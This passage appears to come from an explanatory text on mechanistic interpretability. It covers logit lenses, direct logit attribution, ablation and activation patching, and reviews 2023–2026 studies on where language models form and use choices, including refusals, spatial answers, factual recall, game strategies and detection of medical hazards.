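For example, suppose the model is equally likely to begin its next sentence with "Once" or "If", and that it changes topic in 80% of continuations after "Once" and 10% after "If". Before it writes either word, the probability of a topic change is 45%. Writing "Once" raises it to 80%, even though the two words were equally likely and neither names a topic.

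Bigelow and colleagues found cases in which a single word or symbol changed a model's most likely answer. In a question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer during the first part of the reply. Once the model wrote "Mia" while identifying the actress, almost every continuation ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. In a mathematics problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

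A token's probability barely predicted whether the outcome changed at that token. The correlation was slightly positive, so likely tokens were, if anything, more often turning points. The replies were decoded greedily, so this result is weaker evidence about the unlikely tokens that sampling sometimes produces.

A lens could therefore show "Once" rising smoothly to first place at the position where the reply changes topic. The trace would correctly show which word comes next, but not what that word leads to. Researchers could first generate continuations to find the turning points, then compare topic words across the layers to test whether the new subject was already readable at those points. The first step takes a lot of computation, since analysing a single reply took about a million tokens.

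Abrupt changes were also much more common in some tasks than in others. Bigelow and colleagues tested 30 examples per task. They detected at least one abrupt change in 63% of replies when the model had to join the last letters of several names, and in 43% on MMLU. In story writing, the task closest to an open-ended change of topic, they detected at least one in 7% of replies, or about two stories. The prompt also required each story to finish with one of two given endings.

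### Choices made before the reasoning

At the other extreme, Bigelow and colleagues found no turning points in a task about flipping coins. The prompt states that a coin is heads up, says who turns it over and who does not, and asks whether it is still heads up. The model reasoned step by step before answering, but in most cases the probability of the final answer hardly changed from the first token to the last. They conclude that the model "decides" its response at the start.

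The outcome could also be stable because the model reliably follows the steps correctly. In that case, nearly every continuation would reach the same answer, even if the model's vectors contained no trace of "No" before it wrote the first step.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that models can represent later words before writing the text that leads to them. Leckie and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on rhyming poetry, in which a model represented possible rhymes for the end of a line before it began the line. When the researchers edited that representation, the model changed the earlier words in the line to suit the new rhyme. This goes beyond showing a stable outcome, because it shows that the representation of a future word affected the text before it.

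For the coin task, one could run an open model and compare "Yes" with "No" at every layer at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. This would again require the Jacobian lens, since the next token might be "Let" or "First". The prompts should come in pairs that differ only in whether the second person turns the coin over, which changes the correct answer but almost none of the words. If the gap between "Yes" and "No" followed the correct answer within these pairs, the model would have a readable preference before it wrote any steps. If the gap appeared only after the model wrote the sentence about the second person's action, the written reasoning would more likely be producing the answer. Measuring only at the end of the reply would miss this difference. In the question about the actress, GPT-3.5 was more likely to name Robin Tunney at the start of its reply, but was almost certain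 of Mia Sara by the end.

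## Testing whether a separation reflects a cause

A lens measures a run of the model without changing it. To find out whether the separation between "Sorry" and "Sure" at some layer affects the model's output, researchers have to change something inside the model and observe the result. They often first calculate which parts of the model produced the separation in the final vector.

### Adding up the contributions

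This calculation is known as direct logit attribution. It relies on the final vector being the sum of the token's embedding and everything the layers added. With RMSNorm, and with its divisor $\sigma$ held at the value from the unaltered run, the separation between tokens $a$ and $b$ is also a sum:

$$z_a - z_b = \sum_c \frac{(u_a - u_b)\cdot(\gamma \odot c)}{\sigma}$$

Here $c$ runs over the embedding and the output of every attention head and feed-forward network. The same method works for the difference between two sets' average logits, but it isn't exact for their log-odds, because log-sum-exp is not linear.

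In the earlier example of a two-number residual stream, the first number is the score for "Sorry", the second is the score for "Sure", and normalisation divides both by the vector's length.

| Component | What it adds | Contribution to the separation |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1) | −0.2 |
| Attention head, layer 12 | (4, 0) | 0.8 |
| Feed-forward network, layer 20 | (2, 1) | 0.2 |
| Feed-forward network, layer 25 | (−2, 1) | −0.6 |
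| Total | (4, 3) | 0.2 |

The final vector has a length of 5, and dividing by that length gives logits of 0.8 and 0.6, so "Sorry" leads by 0.2. If the logit lens also divides by 5 at every layer, the change in separation across a layer is exactly what that layer contributed. The layer with the steepest change is then the one with the largest direct contribution.

The attention head contributes most to the lead of "Sorry", but that doesn't show what would happen without it. Removing the head and keeping the other additions fixed gives (0, 3), and "Sure" leads by 1. The sum gives "Sure" a lead of only 0.6, because it doesn't account for the vector's length falling from 5 to 3.

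Removing the head may also change the other additions. Suppose the network in layer 25 lowers the score of "Sorry" only when the head has raised it. Without the head, layer 25 adds nothing and the final vector is (2, 2), a tie. Removing the head then changes the separation by 0.2, a quarter of the head's direct contribution.

In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later one often compensated. They named this the Hydra effect, though researchers now usually call it self-repair. They also found that late feed-forward networks tend to lower the score of the most likely token. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda traced part of self-repair to the final normalisation, which rescales what remains after a component is removed.

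A component can also affect the output without contributing to it directly. If a head in layer 10 writes only to dimensions that the unembedding ignores, its direct contribution is zero, even if later layers cannot produce a refusal without its output.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation tests what a component does by removing it. The researcher records the separation in a normal run, then runs the same prompt again with the component's output set to zero or to its average over many prompts. Setting it to zero can put later layers in a state they never encounter in normal use, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the component's role. The average is usually a milder change. It is also possible to remove only one direction $d$, of length 1, from a vector:

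$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

If removing a component makes the refusal disappear, the component was necessary for it on that prompt. If the refusal remains, the component may be irrelevant, or another one may have taken over. When McKenzie and colleagues removed 26 features, the model's restarts fell by only about a quarter. The remaining restarts may not have depended on those features, or other components may have taken over.

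Activation patching replaces a vector instead of removing it. A researcher stores a vector during the filing-cabinet run and inserts it at the same layer and the corresponding position in the stuck-jar run. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the researcher measures the separation at the output.

A common way to express the effect is as a share of the original difference between the runs:

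$$E = \frac{S_{\text{patched}} - S_{\text{jar}}}{S_{\text{cabinet}} - S_{\text{jar}}}$$

If the log-odds of declining are 2 for the cabinet and −3 for the jar, and the patch raises the jar's to −2, the effect is 0.2 because the patch closes one fifth of the gap. But the model would still most likely explain how to open the jar.

If the jar run ends in a refusal after the patch, the copied vector is sufficient to produce a refusal in that context. Patching the jar run's vector into the cabinet run tests whether the cabinet run's original vector was necessary. If the cabinet run no longer ends in a refusal, the original vector was necessary. If it still does, later layers can rebuild the refusal from the request, which is still available at earlier positions.

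### A relation that is readable from the first layer

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, patched in both directions. They showed vision-language models simple rendered scenes of two objects and asked where one was relative to the other. In some cases, a model always answered correctly when the options were "left" and "right", but nearly always chose "behind" when it was added as a third option.

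The test used 55 extreme cases selected from seven models. In each, the model answered every two-option question correctly, and adding a third direction lowered accuracy by at least 80 percentage points. The average drop was 98 points. Adding an unrelated word such as "violin" instead lowered accuracy by 17 points.

The models still had the information about the scene when they answered wrongly. A linear classifier could recover the true relation from the last position's vector in 99.8% of these cases, averaged over the models at their best layers. Its accuracy was already above 92% at the first layer. With a blank image, its accuracy fell to 14%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

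Ma and colleagues then swapped the last position's vector between matched prompts with two and three options. On average across the models, the vector from the two-option prompt corrected all the wrong answers from about 60% of the way through the layers onward. The vector from the three-option prompt began to make correct answers wrong at about 64%. The true relation was therefore readable many layers before a copied vector could determine the answer.

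The difference between 60% and 64% means little because it is about one layer in a 32-layer model, and because 60% marks the end of a transition while 64% marks the start of one.

In the smallest model, InternVL2-1B, they also looked for the source of the mistake at the position of the added word, "behind". On one test case, patching that position helped up to layer 12 of 24, while patching the last position helped from layer 14. When they patched the added word at layer 12 and then reset the last position at layer 14, about 64% of the improvement disappeared. Much of the influence of "behind" therefore passes to the last position around these layers. If a lens were applied only to the last position, the mistake could seem to begin near layer 14, although its source was already present at the added word.

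### Factual answers

*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) compared readability with effect on the model's replies. The questions had short factual answers, such as a person's country of citizenship. For each answer and layer, Rana averaged the last-position vectors of the questions to which the model gave that answer. The model's eventual answer to a new question counted as readable if the question's vector was closer to the average for that answer than to the average for any other answer of the same kind.

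To test the effect, Rana took questions that the model answered wrongly and moved their vectors from the average for the wrong answer, $c_{\text{given}}$, towards the average for the right one, $c_{\text{right}}$:

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}})$$

| Model | Layer where readability jumps | Readable one layer before | Readable at that layer | Wrong answers corrected at 90% of depth |
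|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 32% | 71% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 28% | 67% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 | 35% | 83% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 | 35% | 74% | 83% |

Before the jump, the moves corrected at most 1% of wrong answers. Random moves of the same length gave the right answer in 2% to 4% of cases at 90% of depth. The readings before the jump were still better than the 11% to 18% that Rana obtained from the spelling of the question alone. The last position therefore held some information about the answer at layers where moving the vector towards another answer had almost no effect.

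In Qwen2.5-7B, the jump comes at layer 20. In the forbidden-word experiments on the same model, copied vectors also affected the output by layer 20, but the logit lens gave the forbidden word almost no probability until layer 22. Although the tasks differ, both results suggest that the last position in this model begins to carry a choice slightly before the logit lens detects it.

### A conversation partner's expertise

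In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied how a model infers its conversation partner's level of expertise. Llama-3.3-70B played both sides of 28 dialogues about planning research. Each speaker was assigned one of four levels, from high-school student to professor, but did not state it. At every fourth layer, they trained a classifier to recognise the partner's level from the vector just before the model wrote its next turn.

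Accuracy was highest at layer 8 of 80, at 79%, and fell close to the chance level of 25% by layer 40. Okamoto and Sarti then replaced the vector from one dialogue with the vector from a matched dialogue by adding the difference between the two. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40. They conclude that the model represents expertise early but only begins to use it around the middle of the network.

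The measurements support a narrower conclusion because the effect is the change in a classifier's output at the last layer, not in the separation between two possible replies. A vector copied in the upper half of the network reaches the last layer nearly intact, so a large effect is expected whether or not the model uses the partner's expertise. The classifiers in that half were also close to chance on dialogues outside their training data, so the last layer's classifier is a poor measure of expertise.

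Okamoto and Sarti also compared the next-token probabilities with and without the patch. Late patches replaced about a third of the five most likely tokens, but the KL divergence was only around $10^{-8}$. A divergence that small means no token's probability changed by more than about 0.01 percentage points, so any tokens that changed rank must have been nearly tied or extremely unlikely. The results show that a difference introduced at layer 8 fades before the last layer, but they do not show that expertise affects the reply from layer 36 onwards.

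*Lagged Coupling* (2026) compares when information becomes readable inside models with when it affects their output, over the course of training instead of across layers. After 1,000 training steps, a classifier could read the answer from the models' internal vectors almost perfectly, but the information appeared in their output only gradually. Interventions had almost no positive effect except at one checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter model. These results are better evidence that readable information can lack an effect than that the effect reliably arrives later.

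### Where to intervene

An intervention at the last position in an early layer can fail because the relevant information is still at other positions. *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with 144 calendar questions of the form "Two months from March is". The study measured how each intervention changed the separation between the model's original answer and a new target month.

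Shifting the vector at the starting month, for example from "March" towards "June", changed the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. Shifting the vector at the last position, from the average for one answer towards the average for another, changed the answer mainly in the last third. The model therefore uses the starting month throughout the lower layers, even though changing the last position there has little effect on the answer.

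Haim and McNamee also separated each vector's direction from its length. At the last position, changing only the direction still shifted the answer in the upper layers. Changing only the length had no effect at any layer. They explain this with the unembedding. If $\hat h$ is the final vector's direction and $\|h\|$ its length, the logits without normalisation are

$$z = \|h\|\, W_U \hat h$$

The direction of the final hidden state determines the order of the logits, and its length multiplies them all by the same number. If the final normalisation is RMSNorm, it removes this scaling. Fixing the divisor in direct logit attribution is harmless when only describing the unaltered run, because a different divisor would change the size of the separation but not which token leads.

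The length test was probably weak, though, because Haim and McNamee rescaled each vector to the average length for another month, and those averages may hardly differ. They also found evidence in ordinary Wikipedia text that direction matters. In the upper layers, vectors with similar directions tended to produce similar next-token predictions, even at positions with different input tokens. The distance between vectors showed no stable relationship with the predictions.

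### Switching strategy

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) studied a change of behaviour that develops over several decisions. Two copies of a model played a game for ten rounds, each choosing A or B in every round. In some runs, the players could exchange a non-binding message before choosing. Across four models and four games, these messages reduced how often a player switched its choice, from 63.8% of rounds to 18.9%.

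To look for a cause inside the models, the researchers used Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B, which both have 28 layers, in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each layer, they computed a direction as the difference between the average vector for messages that proposed mutual benefit and the average vector for messages that put the sender's own score first.

They first selected decisions from games with messages, deleted the current message from each prompt, and added this direction at the last position. At early layers, the immediate effects on the separation between A and B were small and sometimes had the opposite sign. From about layer 18, the effects were larger and consistently favoured A compared with random vectors of the same length.

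They then removed the direction at every choice and let the model play all ten rounds. Up to layer 18, this had no significant effect on switching. Both models switched more often when the intervention was at layer 20, 22 or 24, and Falcon also did so at layer 26. The largest increase in Qwen was at layer 22, where the switching rate rose from 6% to 70%. In Falcon, the rate rose by 58 percentage points at layer 20.

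Even with this much switching, Qwen usually gave one option most of the probability in each round. The average entropy at layer 22 was 0.125, about the entropy of a 97%/3% split. The separation in any single round would therefore show a clear preference for A or B, but not that the model was about to switch in the next round. Each choice is also added to the model's input history, so a small change in one round can affect all later rounds.

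Lorè and colleagues used random directions as a control when adding vectors but not when removing them, so removing some other direction might also have increased switching. The two kinds of message also differed in which action they favoured, so the direction may represent a preference for A as much as an intention to cooperate.

### Missed medical hazards

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing what a model represents makes it possible to correct its mistakes. Of the 400 medical messages in the test, 144 described a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. According to a keyword search, Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of these hazards and missed 79.

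They used the logit lens at the end of the prompt to track six words: "911", "emergency", "ambulance", "urgent", "danger" and "hospital". The table shows the words' average rank in a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, where 1 is the top rank. The last column gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

| Layer (of 0 to 27) | 79 missed hazards | 65 detected hazards | Difference in ranks | Standardised difference |
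|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 118,768 | 118,576 | 192 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 106,619 | 106,544 | 75 | 0.17 |
| 14 | 105,832 | 105,586 | 246 | 0.66 |
| 21 | 103,951 | 103,247 | 704 | 1.09 |
| 22 | 103,984 | 103,081 | 903 | 1.39 |
| 27 | 16,370 | 13,380 | 2,990 | 1.37 |

Even at the last layer, one of these words reached the top 100 in only one detected case and no missed cases. This is unsurprising, because a reply is more likely to begin with "This message" than with "ambulance". The words do rank slightly higher when the model goes on to report the hazard, so their ranks carry some information about the outcome.

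A classifier trained on the model's vectors separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. The model itself detected 45% of hazards, and Basu and colleagues describe the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action. But subtracting the two figures is not meaningful, because AUROC measures how often the classifier scores a hazardous message above a harmless one, not the share of hazards it detects.

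The classifier may also have relied on the source of the messages. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient encounters. A classifier that only distinguished the two sources would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The keyword search also missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A more complete search raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 105, leaving 39 missed.

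To correct the missed cases, Basu and colleagues subtracted the average vector for missed hazards from the average for detected ones, scaled the result to length 1, and added it to the last position at different strengths. They did this at layer 22 and, as a separate method, at layer 23. They call the layer 22 method activation patching, but it does not copy a vector from another run. They also trained a sparse autoencoder at layer 14 and increased the activity of 20 features associated with hazards.

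| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Autoencoder features, layer 14 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |

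At strength 1, the chosen directions did no better than a random one. At strength 5, the layer-22 direction corrected 16 missed hazards and the random direction only 3, so the chosen direction seems to affect the reply. Strength 10 had no random control, and even at that strength 60 of the 79 missed hazards remained uncorrected.

A second model, Steerling-8B, computes its output partly from named medical concepts that a user can adjust. Changing the concepts linked to hazards corrected 17 of 85 missed cases but lost 25 of 47 detected ones. Changing random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29.

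### When an intervention fails

Basu and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to use the model's internal knowledge to correct its answers. But the interventions may have been poor, and several details of the study support this. A strength of 1 adds a vector of length 1, however long the original vector is. Qwen's vectors have 3,584 numbers. If these were typically about 1 in size, the vector would have a length of about 60, and adding a vector of length 1 would change it by less than 2%.

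The autoencoder result is even harder to interpret because changing random features also had no effect on any of the outcomes. The method may have been too weak to reveal a cause if there was one. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but they did not test this. Comparing the altered and unaltered vectors a few layers later would show whether the difference had faded.

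The result of a test can also depend on the type of intervention. Haim and McNamee could change the model's answer by adding a vector at the starting month in the lower layers. When they instead replaced that position's direction with the average direction for another month, the answer didn't change at any layer. A researcher who had tried only the second method might have concluded that the model did not use the starting month.

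The small size of a move cannot explain every failure. Rana found that just before readability jumped, moving the vector towards the right answer by 5% to 8% of its length corrected at most 1% of wrong answers. At the first tested layer after the jump, moves of 6% to 8% corrected 4% to 16%. In Llama-3.2-1B, Rana also made the early moves much larger. Moves of 44% of the vector's length were large enough to change up to 28% of replies, but they produced the right answer in at most 4%, no more often than random moves did.

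*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) describes similar checks in models that process speech. Some information that a classifier could read had very little influence on the models' answers, and further tests examined whether this was because the interventions made too small a change or because later layers did not respond to it. In one combination of model and dataset, the changes reached the final logits but rarely altered the answer, so an intervention can move a separation without reversing the choice.

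When an intervention fails, even in a well-controlled test, the result applies only to the position where the researcher intervened. Rana suggests that the answer may reach the last position only at the jump and overwrite anything added there in earlier layers, but did not test this. The early-layer patches in the expertise study may have failed for the same reason, because the whole dialogue was still available at earlier positions. Also copying the vectors at those positions would show whether the early information matters there.

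Training can also show that a model could use information it had not been using. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned only the language part of their models on scenes of a single pair of objects, accuracy on the 55 selected cases rose from 2% to 92% with three answer options. The parts that process images did not change, so they must already have supplied enough information to answer correctly. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so this doesn't show that the original models used that information when they chose the wrong option.

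Suppose a lens shows "Sorry" ahead of "Sure" at the last position in layer 12 of the filing-cabinet run, but replacing that position's vector with the one from the jar run doesn't stop the refusal. If the same replacement at layer 20 does stop it, the method works and the layer 12 vector at the last position was not necessary for the refusal. The next step would be to replace the layer 12 vectors at the words "filing cabinet" and "without the key". If that stops the refusal, its cause was already present at layer 12, but at those words rather than at the last position.
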